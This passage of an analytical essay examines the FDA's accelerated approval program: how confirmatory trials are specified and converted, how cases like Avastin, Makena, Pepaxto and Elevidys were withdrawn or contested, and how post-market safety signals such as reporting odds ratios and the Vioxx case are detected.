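Of the requirements, 81 percent named endpoints; 44 percent included a clinical endpoint and 37 percent named only surrogates. FDA therefore did not ask in writing for a direct measure of benefit to patients in more than half of the requirements. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers an overlapping set of approvals and has similar figures. FDA asked for randomisation in 68 percent of cases, for a stated number of patients in 24 percent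 and for overall survival in 24 percent.

Some of the same researchers later sent FDA a memo, Parikh, Kurian and colleagues' *Policy Recommendations for Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2025). It reports that companies' trials followed the written specifications more than 99 percent of the time, and concludes that gaps in the wording lead directly to weaker trials. The compliance figure is important because it means FDA mostly gets what it asks for. The conclusion about gaps doesn't quite follow, because a company may randomise patients without being told to, and a requirement that names a protocol need not repeat the enrolment target already in it. The table shows how much FDA left open in writing, not how many trials were poor.

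Lynch and Kurian then compared the requirements for approvals that FDA eventually converted with those for approvals that ended in withdrawal. Of the requirements for converted approvals, 27 percent specified less than a year of follow-up and 27 percent allowed endpoints other than overall or progression-free survival. For withdrawn approvals, the figures were zero and 4 percent. Trials that companies submitted on time were more likely than late ones to have a primary endpoint other than overall or progression-free survival (37 versus 6 percent) and to be a continuation of the trial behind the early approval (37 versus 8 percent). They were also less often blinded (20 versus 42 percent) and ran at fewer sites (110 versus 156).

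The researchers conclude that less rigorous requirements and trials were more likely to be on time and to lead to conversion. But not every difference they list is a matter of rigour. A trial at 110 sites isn't worse than one at 156, and a single randomised trial that reports tumour shrinkage first and survival later is one of the better designs available. Requirements that led to conversion were also more likely to name a specific trial (71 versus 36 percent), which is a sign of more planning. The differences in endpoints and blinding better support the researchers' conclusion.

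They still don't prove that easy requirements cause conversions. FDA may allow a short trial with a simple endpoint because the drug is obviously good. The drug's quality would then explain both the easy requirement and the conversion. The earlier finding that drugs which lengthened survival converted faster than those which did not gives this explanation some support. A trial can be quick because the effect is large or because the question is easy, and we can't tell which from the date the company submits its report.

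This is a serious problem for any scheme judged by how many studies finish on time. Suppose FDA requires 100 studies. Eighty are survival trials, of which companies finish half on time, and 20 are simple follow-up reports on the original patients, of which they finish 90 percent on time. The overall on-time rate is 58 percent. If FDA, under criticism for delays, instead asks for 20 survival trials and 80 follow-up reports, the on-time rate rises to 82 percent, but the number of survival trials finished on time falls from 40 to 10. The rate rises because officials chose questions that are easier to answer, without any company becoming more diligent or anyone breaking a rule.

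Companies also have little incentive to run demanding confirmatory trials. In records of 63,434 patients, Parikh and colleagues found that prescribing rose by 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by 1 point after conversion to regular approval. The second rise may have been small partly because doctors had already read the trial results by the time FDA acted on them. But a company that has most of its sales before the confirmatory trial's results are out can gain little from a demanding trial, and might lose the approval because of it.

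Parikh and colleagues propose a checklist for every requirement, with enrolment targets and interim milestones, sufficiently long follow-up, randomisation and blinding where feasible, and a preference for overall survival or validated surrogates. The checklist would make the on-time rate more meaningful but would probably also lower it, since rigour and speed are in tension, as the memo notes. Anyone who publishes an on-time rate could reduce the problem with less effort by also publishing the share of studies that measured a clinical endpoint.

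### How far the defence goes

Defenders of the program object to the standard used to judge it. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, a biotechnology trade-press commentary on the 2024 study, points out that FDA never made a survival gain a condition of conversion, and that a missing survival result isn't evidence that a drug fails to extend life. An FDA spokesperson said in BioSpace's *AACR* that confirmatory studies had verified clinical benefit in the vast majority of accelerated approvals.

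The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "verified". Of the 39 indications that had reached an outcome, 29 (74 percent) were verified in the sense that FDA accepted the evidence, and 20 (51 percent) in the sense that patients lived longer or felt better. The program looks better when patients are counted instead of indications. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 80 percent of the 178,708 Medicare patients who got cancer drugs early were taking them for an indication that FDA later converted. But that figure also depends on FDA's definition, so it can't be used to judge whether the definition is a good one.

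Some of the missing results may still arrive. If all seven pending indications in the 2024 study eventually show a gain in survival or quality of life, the share with such a gain will rise from 43 to 59 percent (27 of 46). The share is unlikely to reach that maximum, because withdrawals tend to take longer than conversions.

A related reply is that survival takes years to measure, so FDA has to convert accelerated approvals to regular ones on other evidence and wait for the survival data. This is plainly true of slow cancers. BioCentury notes that people newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, now live about ten years, up from two, and few companies would run a trial that long.

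Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, tested whether the evidence appears later. They searched for results published up to December 2024 from 77 confirmatory trials behind conversions of approvals from 1992 to 2021. At conversion, 25 trials had shown a survival gain and 52 had not. Over a median of five further years, a gain emerged for 7 of the 52, or about one in seven. Nine trials had shown improved quality of life at conversion, and 4 more did so later. For the drugs with no later survival gain, the search can't distinguish those that don't lengthen life from those whose makers stopped looking, and five years may be too short for a slow cancer. Even so, patients who are told at conversion that survival data will follow have little reason to expect them.

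Switching between groups is a better explanation for a missing survival gain. Patients in the control group often move to the new drug when their cancer grows, either because the trial allows it or because a doctor can now prescribe it. Suppose the imagined pill adds an average of six months of life, whenever a patient starts it. If half of the control group switches, that group gains an average of three months, and the trial measures a difference of only three months. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it must detect, so halving the difference raises the requirement from 600 patients to about 2,400. If everyone in the control group switches, the trial shows no difference even though the pill works.

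BioCentury adds that patients may refuse to join unless they can switch, so investigators can't always forbid it. A trial that allows switching measures whether taking the drug now is better than taking it later, which is useful to know but isn't the original question. Switching shrinks a true survival gain but doesn't turn it into a loss, so it can't explain a trial in which patients on the drug clearly died sooner. It also doesn't justify leaving out quality of life, which investigators can measure before anyone switches.

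For this reason, specialists may prefer progression-free survival when switching is common and patients live long after their cancer grows. *Overcoming the challenges of drug development in platinum-resistant ovarian cancer* recommends it when patients typically live more than 18 months after progression, but with placebo controls and independent reviewers who read the scans without knowing which treatment each patient had. Judging when a tumour has started to grow leaves more room for bias than recording a death, so blinding matters more when a trial measures progression instead of survival. The punctual trials in Lynch and Kurian's sample were blinded less often.

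Delayed progression can also be valuable in itself. It may keep a patient well enough to receive a curative treatment, or let them move from one drug to the next and gain some time from each. BioCentury's best example is Gleevec, a drug for chronic myelogenous leukaemia. FDA gave it early approval in 2001 and converted that to full approval two years later, based on progression-free survival. Gleevec turned a fatal disease into a manageable one, although no randomised trial designed to detect a survival gain has ever tested it. If only a survival trial could confirm a drug, Gleevec would have remained unconfirmed, so the nine conversions without evidence of longer or better life can't all be presumed errors.

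The case for Gleevec is convincing because the drug's effect was enormous and doctors knew what happened to patients without it. That argument doesn't work for a drug that holds a tumour back for six weeks and causes constant nausea. The improvement in myeloma also doesn't show that each of the 17 drugs approved for it since 2003 contributed, since a few very good ones could account for most of the gain. Investigators can test whether delaying a tumour's growth benefits patients in itself by asking them how they feel, as Cliff recommends for less aggressive cancers. The 67 confirmatory trials without quality-of-life results are harder to defend than the ones without survival results, because investigators can give patients a questionnaire without waiting ten years.

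BioCentury also defends testing a drug in patients other than those it was approved for. People who can already get the drug on prescription are hard to recruit, and the company may discover a new use for it. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's head of cancer medicine, said that "a failed trial does not mean a failed drug," and a drug that fails in the new patients may still work for those it was approved for.

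It is fair to give a failure in newly diagnosed patients little weight as evidence about patients whom standard treatment has already failed, but the same then applies to a success. FDA can't consistently treat the success as confirmation while setting the failure aside. There is some reason to weigh the two differently, since a success at least proves that the drug is active against the disease. But it doesn't show how much longer the previously treated patients can expect to live.

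## What happened when a study failed: withdrawal and its delays

When a cancer drug has failed its confirmatory trial, it has usually lost its approval for that use, but the withdrawal has tended to come more than a year after the bad result. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials of accelerated approval cancer drugs*, found 16 cancer indications whose completed trials had missed their main goal. According to FDA's *Withdrawn*, the agency's public list of cancer indications that have lost accelerated approval, 12 of the 16 had been withdrawn by the end of 2022.

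Outside cancer, failed trials have had less effect. Among 57 indications approved between 1992 and May 2018, nine confirmatory trials failed to verify a benefit. By early 2022, failed trials had led to only one withdrawal, which came more than eleven years after approval.

### From a bad result to a final order

Suppose the imagined lung cancer pill fails its survival trial. As Beakes-Read and colleagues describe the process, FDA usually first discusses with the company why the trial failed and whether a different one could still settle the question. If FDA sees no way forward, it asks the company to give up the indication, and most companies agree. If the company refuses, FDA sends a formal notice proposing withdrawal. The company can contest it, and the FDA Commissioner, or an official acting for the Commissioner, makes the final decision. Doctors can keep prescribing the pill during this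 process.

A company could sensibly contest a withdrawal even if it expected to lose, because it can keep selling the drug in the meantime. Suppose the pill brings in $200 million a year and a contest costs $10 million in lawyers and experts. An 11-month contest would protect about $183 million in sales, and a 30-month one would protect $500 million.

A company might benefit even more by never producing a result. Endpoints News' *How a pharma company bought 2 accelerated approvals* describes a firm that bought two approvals, never ran the confirmatory trials, and made money from the approvals until FDA stopped it. The BMJ reported that ICER, a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, complained in 2021 that companies had little incentive to run these trials without "credible threats" of withdrawal.

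Waiting lets FDA officials avoid a fight, though they don't profit from the delay. Gyawali and colleagues write that the agency regards withdrawal as administratively and socially difficult. Some patients and doctors are convinced the drug has helped them, and a run of withdrawals might make the original approvals look careless. Waiting can also be the right decision if the trial had a flaw that another trial could fix.

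Surprisingly few companies fight a withdrawal, given what delay is worth to them. One likely reason is that they usually lose only an indication, not the whole product. Almost all the drugs in the Gyawali sample that lost an indication stayed on sale for other uses. Two of the three drugs whose makers did fight, Makena and Pepaxto, had no other approved use. Another likely reason is that the company has to deal with the same agency over its next application.

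Withdrawal is slow even when no one contests it. In the same sample, the median time from the announcement of negative results to withdrawal was 1.6 years. The fastest withdrawal took three months and involved olaratumab, a sarcoma drug whose confirmatory trial found no survival gain and a worse result on progression. The slowest, atezolizumab for bladder cancer, took almost four years. Formal withdrawal dates can be misleading, though. FDA restricted access to the lung cancer drug gefitinib within six months of the negative results, but its maker didn't formally withdraw the indication for another eight years, so the median excludes it.

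In April 2021, FDA asked its panel of outside cancer experts to review six unresolved cancer indications that had failed their confirmatory trials. All six were for immunotherapies, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. The panel voted to withdraw two and to keep four until another trial could report, so the delay for those four was a deliberate decision and not just inaction. The companies withdrew the first two in July. FDA's list shows that two of the other four, both for atezolizumab, were later withdrawn as well, the breast cancer indication about five months after a 7–2 vote to keep it and the bladder cancer indication about nineteen months after a 10–1 vote.

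### Thirty-one cancer withdrawals

Kaltenboeck and colleagues report six cancer withdrawals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The dates on FDA's list show the increase starting slightly earlier, in 2020. The list has no withdrawals in the program's first 18 years, six between November 2011 and October 2013, and then none for more than six years. Two followed in 2020, and 23 more between February 2021 and November 2024.

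FDA ordered only two of these 31 withdrawals, those of Avastin and Pepaxto. Companies withdrew the other 29 themselves, though some of these withdrawals were not entirely voluntary. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reported that Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, Merck and Roche had each dropped a cancer indication since late December 2020. All four said they had consulted FDA, whose cancer centre was reviewing approvals with failed trials across the industry. Within two years, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 20 accelerated approvals, and Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* attributes almost all of them to that review.

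Withdrawals have also become faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval of accelerated approval cancer drug indications*, found that the median time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. As with conversions, part of that drop arises only because recent approvals have had less time to fail.

FDA's list allows a fairer comparison when limited to approvals with at least five years of follow-up. Of the indications approved between 1992 and 2013, two were withdrawn within five years. Of those approved in the six years from 2014 to 2019, nine were. Some increase was expected because FDA was granting more approvals by then. But among indications that were eventually withdrawn, the share withdrawn within five years also rose, from two of nine to nine of 14, so the speed-up is at least partly real.

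Tibau and colleagues recorded the reasons for the 31 withdrawals in their study. Twelve were for lack of benefit, nine for missing confirmatory data and ten for concerns about safety, efficacy or both. Almost a third of the withdrawals therefore happened without the evidence that early approval was supposed to produce. Withdrawing a drug for missing data enforces the terms of early approval but doesn't show whether the drug worked.

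The same researchers looked for early signs of trouble by comparing withdrawn indications with converted ones. The clearest sign was a low score for the first trial on the European scale of clinical benefit. After adjustment for other trial features, indications with a low score had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. The odds were about three quarters lower for drugs with breakthrough designation, and also for drugs aimed at a particular genetic change in the tumour. These estimates are rough because there were only 31 withdrawals to study, and the plausible range for the 4.6 figure ran from 1.5 to 14.

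Such signs could help FDA decide which drugs to watch, but they would be a poor basis for refusing approval. Two thirds of the trials scored low. If the odds ratio applied to the whole sample, about 30 percent of the low-scoring indications would have been withdrawn, against 9 percent of the rest. Refusing all 86 low-scoring indications would have prevented roughly 26 withdrawals, but it would also have blocked about 60 indications that FDA later converted, though not always on proof that patients lived longer or better.

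Withdrawal can also lead to better use of a drug. The maker of the leukaemia drug gemtuzumab ozogamicin withdrew it because of failed trials and dangerous side effects. Six years later, in 2017, FDA approved it again at a lower dose and for a different group of patients. Gefitinib came back in 2015 for patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation. In both cases further research changed who gets the drug or how much they get, which is institutional learning in the full sense.

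### Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto

Companies have contested FDA's proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval only three times, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Proposal to withdraw | Final order | Length of contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
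| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer that had spread because it delayed the cancer's growth, although patients hadn't lived longer. Later trials found no survival gain either. Gyawali and colleagues report that the drug delayed progression in those trials, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues say it didn't. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival gain to deaths caused by the treatment, a harm that tumour scans can't detect. Genentech, the manufacturer, appealed against the withdrawal and got a public hearing, but lost. Even so, the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often cited Avastin as a case where the system worked, because FDA followed its procedure and reached a clear decision in under a year.

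Makena, a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, took much longer to withdraw. In its first trial, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, but the trial wasn't designed to test whether their babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on illness and death among the newborns.

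Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing, sets out the dispute in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023). Covis, the manufacturer of Makena, conceded that the confirmatory trial hadn't verified a benefit to babies. But it argued that the trial had enrolled mostly women outside the United States who were at lower risk, and so had too few early births to detect an effect. It also presented a new analysis suggesting the drug worked better in women with a worse recent history of early birth.

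These were reasonable things to check. FDA's drug centre looked for an effect in the trial's preplanned subgroups and in women with several risk factors, and found none. It then applied Covis's new analysis to a similar group in the first trial, and the pattern did not reappear. If higher-risk women did respond better, the effect would be expected to appear there too. The advisory committee voted 15–0 that the confirmatory trial had not verified a benefit, and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena was effective at preventing early births.

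The dates in Witten's report also show what took up the 30 months. The company asked for a hearing nine days after the proposal and, with an extension, filed its full response within two months. FDA then took eight and a half months to grant the hearing. The hearing took place fourteen months later, after the two sides had argued over documents and procedure and FDA had assembled a committee. The final decision came almost six months after that. The company's own filings account for only a small part of the delay, so withdrawal can be slow even if the manufacturer doesn't stall.

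The dispute over withdrawing Makena took up only about a fifth of the drug's twelve years on the market. FDA did not propose withdrawal until almost ten years had passed, so even an immediate hearing would have left women taking the drug for most of that time.

Pepaxto was the first test of the faster withdrawal procedure that Congress created in 2022. Its confirmatory trial, which compared it with another myeloma drug, missed its goal on progression, and patients on Pepaxto appeared to die sooner. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) traces the case day by day. The manufacturer, Oncopeptides, filed its appeal on day 28 and had a two-hour online meeting with FDA on day 87. The final order came on day 231. The wait for a decision after the meeting took up more than half of that time, and the new law set no deadline for the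 decision.

The improvement from 30 months for Makena to seven for Pepaxto is smaller than it looks. FDA's outside experts voted 14–2 against Pepaxto in September 2022, ten months before the formal proposal, whereas Makena's committee hearing fell within its 30 months. Measured from the committee's vote, Pepaxto took about 17 months to remove and Makena took under six, but Makena's figure is that low only because so much of the procedure came before its hearing. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that FDA guidance now puts the committee meeting before the proposal in every case. That may be sensible, but it will also make future contested withdrawals look shorter when counted from the proposal, whether or not patients stop getting ineffective drugs any sooner.

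Oncopeptides also asked to keep selling Pepaxto, perhaps to a smaller group of patients, while it ran more studies. Peter Marks, the official who decided the appeal, refused. He was deciding whether the drug should stay on the market as currently approved, and he held that leaving it there during further studies would go against what Congress intended. In 2021, FDA had let the four immunotherapy indications remain during further studies, but it had not begun formal withdrawal proceedings against them. A company that wants more time therefore has good reason to negotiate before FDA sends a formal notice.

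FDA's internal council on accelerated approval reviewed the Pepaxto case in 2024. The review was at least an attempt at the fifth step, in which experience with one product changes how the next one is handled.

### Ocaliva, Elevidys and Exondys 51

The trial results in the contested cases were fairly clear. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also describe three drugs for which FDA made exceptions, and with those it is harder to say what the agency should have done.

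The FDA approved Ocaliva in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2024 because patients taking the drug were no less likely to die or need a liver transplant. The manufacturer, Intercept, pointed to a more favourable comparison with untreated patients in ordinary medical records. Such comparisons can mislead because patients who get a new drug often differ from those who don't.

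FDA's advisers were not persuaded, and the agency refused full approval because the trial had failed. It let Ocaliva stay on sale while it considered more data, although some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. Sales ended only after FDA found further safety problems in 2025 and asked Intercept to withdraw the drug, which Intercept agreed to do.

FDA went further with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and granted it full approval after a failed trial. Duchenne is a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated children improved by 2.6 points and children on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Treated children did better on some other measures, such as how quickly they could stand up, but the trial wasn't designed to draw conclusions from those. Parents and patient groups said these gains mattered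 to them. FDA converted its earlier approval to full approval for children who could still walk, and added an accelerated approval for those who could not.

Several patients died of acute liver failure after receiving the gene therapy Elevidys. FDA skipped the usual withdrawal process and demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the therapy. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who can walk. A fast halt makes sense when people are dying, but this one protected only patients who hadn't yet been treated. Elevidys is given once and can't be taken back, and nearly 1,000 patients had already received it.

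The parents were right that the movement scale may miss changes that matter in daily life. A new trial with standing up as its main measure would have been a better remedy. If FDA picks the favourable measures after seeing the results, it can make almost any trial look like a success, since some measures will improve by luck.

Sarepta's first Duchenne drug, Exondys 51, shows that a drug can stay on the market for years without an answer on whether it works. It is meant to help the body make a shortened form of dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack. Key FDA staff thought that dystrophin would have to reach at least 10 percent of normal levels to predict a benefit. Patients in the trials produced less than 1 percent and did no better on a walking test. FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016, despite sharp internal disagreement. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirmatory data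 and was still selling the drug in April 2026.

In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory results for two drugs that work in a similar way to Exondys 51. After 96 weeks, patients on these drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. This is some evidence against Exondys 51, but it isn't a test of that drug, which targets a different group of patients. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval for the two drugs it tested.

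### Whether doctors stopped prescribing

Withdrawing an indication doesn't automatically end a drug's use for that disease. If the drug is still sold for another disease, doctors can keep prescribing it for the old one. Medical records of what doctors did give a different impression from treatment guidelines, which set out what experts told them to do.

Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, studied five indications that companies later withdrew, using the records of 4,342 patients. Before publication of the negative trial, these drugs made up 35.5 percent of the treatments that eligible patients started. Between publication and withdrawal, the share was 15.7 percent. Most of the fall thus seems to have come before the formal withdrawal, which suggests that doctors were responding to the evidence. Better alternatives may also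 have arrived in the meantime, and the study can't separate the two. (For one of the five, nivolumab in small cell lung cancer, the listed publication date comes after the withdrawal, so its figures don't fit this pattern of events.)

Doctors also continued to prescribe pembrolizumab after its negative trial, though less often. It accounted for 39 percent of treatment starts in eligible stomach cancer patients during the three years between the trial and the withdrawal, down from 71 percent.

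Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a later study that also found that use declined after negative results. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reports from the same research that use of atezolizumab rose by 16 per million patients before the negative trial and fell by 28 per million after withdrawal.

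Guideline committees were slower to react. Gyawali and colleagues checked the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guidelines, which US cancer doctors use widely, for 14 indications with failed trials. The committees had revised all the guidelines after the negative results came out and had cited those results, yet they had removed only three of the 14 recommendations. Eight still had one of the two highest ratings.

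The same 14 show a clearer pattern when sorted by their legal status in May 2021. Six had already lost their approval. Of these, the committees had removed three and downgraded two to the lowest category, and only Avastin for breast cancer kept a high rating. Of the eight that were still approved, the committees had removed none and put none in the lowest category. This suggests that the committees waited for the approval to end, although companies may have given up the clearest failures first. If the committees did wait, a slow withdrawal can also prolong Medicare payment, because Medicare uses NCCN recommendations to decide which cancer drugs to pay for.

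Japanese regulators, by comparison, rarely withdraw drugs. Hakariya, Ozaki and Tanimoto (2025), in *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals*, examined seven cancer drug indications withdrawn in the United States but still approved in Japan. Japanese guidelines recommended four of them. The reasons differ a good deal from drug to drug, so this is not necessarily a failure to learn.

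For gefitinib, the Japanese guideline recommends the drug only for patients with the relevant mutation, as FDA now does. For atezolizumab in breast cancer, the Japanese experts relied on a trial that combined it with one form of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and reported a survival gain of 7.5 months. The failed trial behind the US withdrawal used a different form. For Avastin, the experts pooled nine trials, accepted that the drug doesn't lengthen life, and recommended it anyway, presumably because it delays progression. Only the gemtuzumab recommendation is hard to defend, because it is for the original high dose, which proved to carry a risk of fatal liver damage in the United States. FDA has since replaced that dose with a lower one.

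Makena's withdrawal also prompted new statements from two groups that write guidelines, the main US societies for obstetrics and for high-risk pregnancy, according to the Indian Health Service's notice to its clinicians, *FDA Announces Decision to Withdraw Approval of Makena® (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection)*.

### Good selection or reluctance to act

Beakes-Read and colleagues counted 32 withdrawals among 278 accelerated approvals of all kinds. They see this as a good sign, arguing that FDA mostly picks drugs that work and that a few failures are to be expected when drugs are approved quickly. Gyawali and colleagues examine the failures and conclude that FDA often doesn't act promptly when a trial goes badly.

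The share of approvals withdrawn doesn't show how reliably a regulator acts on failed trials. Two regulators could each approve 100 drugs and withdraw ten, even if one chose its drugs well and removed all ten that failed, while the other chose badly and removed only ten of the 40 that failed. To tell them apart, we need to know how many trials failed, how many of those failures led to withdrawal, and how long withdrawal took.

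The record for cancer drugs is now moderately good, with 12 of the 16 failures in the Gyawali sample ending in withdrawal. FDA converted one of the other four, nivolumab for melanoma, to regular approval because other trials of the drug had succeeded. It is harder to see why FDA converted Avastin for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, since patients had neither lived longer nor felt better. Outside cancer, there was only one withdrawal after nine failed trials. That looks much more like reluctance to withdraw drugs, although several of the trials may have tested the same drug and some may have been seriously flawed.

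The number of failures also depends on how hard the trials were to pass. In all 16 failed cases, overall survival was a main endpoint. The same team had earlier found that only about a fifth of confirmatory trials for cancer drugs used that endpoint. If the rest had also measured survival, more would probably have failed. So lenient trials can keep the withdrawal rate low, even if FDA has not become better at selecting drugs and acts on every failure it sees.

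Of the 23 cancer indications withdrawn from 2021 to 2024, five had been approved in 2015 or earlier and had been on sale for seven to ten years. This suggests that earlier withdrawals were few partly because of neglect, and not only because there was little to remove. But FDA had approved the other 18 in 2016 or later, when it was granting many more approvals of this kind, so most of the withdrawals were of recent approvals that had failed.

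A public register could largely settle whether good selection or reluctance to withdraw drugs better explains FDA's record. For every confirmatory trial, it would list the main endpoint, the date the company learned the result, FDA's decision and the reasons for it. Independent reviewers could then judge the results without knowing what FDA had done. If they would have removed about as many drugs as FDA did, that would strongly support good selection, but if they would have removed many more, reluctance would be the better explanation.

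Without such a register, recent events are hard to interpret. In March 2026, Ipsen said it would withdraw tazemetostat for a lymphoma and a rare sarcoma, after a trial found a risk of new blood cancers that outweighed the benefit, according to OncLive's *The OncFive* (2026). In April, FDA removed the lymphoma indication of another drug, Xpovio, the first withdrawal of an accelerated approval in cancer since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). The gap in 2025 could mean that FDA had cleared its backlog and few new trials had failed, or that it had stopped pressing companies whose trials had failed.

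## How unforeseen harms are found once a product is in use

Harms too rare or too slow to show up in small trials are the clearest example of what can be learned only after release. When FDA publishes a safety signal (a pattern suggesting that a drug may cause a harm), it usually acts, almost always by changing the drug's label. A 2007 law allowed FDA to order safety studies, but it is much less clear whether these studies help it find harms sooner.

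The FDA looks for unforeseen harms by collecting reports from people who suspect that a drug has hurt someone, and by searching insurance and hospital records for patterns that people may not have reported.

### What a pile of reports can show

Suppose the imagined lung cancer pill is on sale and one patient's liver fails. A doctor who suspects the pill can report it but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must pass on the reports it receives. These reports used to go into the FAERS database. On March 11, 2026, FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), without changing what companies must submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). FDA had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, on products ranging from vaccines to animal food. AEMS publishes reports as they come in instead of every quarter.

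A single report proves little, since livers also fail for other reasons. Analysts therefore check whether liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about the pill, often using a measure called the reporting odds ratio. Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports about the pill, including 20 of liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, including 500 of liver failure.

| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | All reports |
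|---|---|---|---|
| The pill | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The odds that a report about the pill concerns liver failure are a/b, or 20 to 980. For the other drugs they are c/d, or 500 to 99,500. The ratio of these odds is ad/bc, or (20 × 99,500) / (980 × 500), which is about 4.1. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.4. Even the lower end is well above 1, so the result deserves a closer look.

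The ratio of 4.1 doesn't mean that the pill makes liver failure four times as likely. The table doesn't include the number of people who took the pill, so nobody can work out a rate from it. The ratio would be 4.1 whether 10,000 people took the pill, which would make 20 reports one for every 500 users, or a million did, which would make them one for every 50,000.

The number of unreported cases is also missing. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported. If doctors reported one case in ten, the pill's 20 reports would stand for 200 cases, some of which would have happened without the pill. (Counts of AI incidents have the same two gaps.)

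The ratio can also change when nothing new has happened to patients. If a news story about the pill prompts doctors to report 40 old cases of liver failure, the ratio rises from 4.1 to about 12. If they instead report 1,000 cases of nausea, it falls to 2. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, a 2026 editorial, makes the general point that such an estimate reflects the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends checking it against databases from other countries. That helps with reporting habits particular to one country, but less with a scare that makes the news worldwide.

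Voluntary reporting works best for unusual harms. A doctor who sees sudden liver failure in a previously healthy 30-year-old will probably ask about new drugs. A heart attack in a 74-year-old who takes a painkiller for arthritis is unsurprising, so the doctor may never suspect the drug.

### From a signal to a warning

Every quarter, FDA publishes the potential signals it has found in these reports. The list for July to September 2025, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, has 13 entries. By mid-December, FDA had updated the labels for two of them and was still deciding what to do about the other 11. One of the updated labels was for Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It now warns of life-threatening clots in the veins of the gut, which can follow the acute liver injury that the therapy sometimes causes.

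Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed all 603 signals that FDA published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them. It acted on 322 of those (78 percent) and decided the other 91 needed no action. The actions included 319 label changes and 59 public warnings. FDA had resolved 93 percent of the signals that were at least three years old, so most of the unresolved ones were recent.

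FDA followed through on these signals far more often than it did after failed confirmatory trials outside cancer, but the decision was easier. A new warning leaves the drug on sale, and the manufacturer has less reason to fight it than a withdrawal. The 78 percent covers only signals that FDA had already chosen to publish, typically about 48 a year, so it doesn't measure how many real harms in the database went unnoticed.

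Dhodapkar and colleagues then looked for published research on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. FDA had resolved 76 of them, and they found relevant research on 57 of those. At least one study supported FDA's decision for only 17 of the 57 (30 percent). Published assessments from Sentinel, FDA's record-searching system, were relevant to four signals, and none supported the agency's action.

FDA may still have been right about the other 40. About 70 percent of the publications were case reports or small series, which describe a few patients and can't establish how often a reaction occurs with and without the drug. The researchers suggest that FDA may be acting on evidence it hasn't made public, or that it should evaluate signals more thoroughly. Some reactions may also be distinctive enough for a handful of cases to justify a warning. If several patients develop the same severe rash on a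 drug, recover when they stop taking it and develop the rash again when they restart, FDA doesn't need to wait for a large study.

Still, a false warning may frighten patients away from a useful drug, and a long list of doubtful warnings makes the important ones easier to miss. An agency that adds warnings on weak evidence should therefore check them later, but the published record doesn't show much checking.

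### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller approved in 1999, is the best-known case of a common harm that voluntary reports failed to reveal. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018), FDA received early evidence of the harm in June 2000 from a large trial. In that trial, 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The initial interpretation was that naproxen had protected patients, and Vioxx's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

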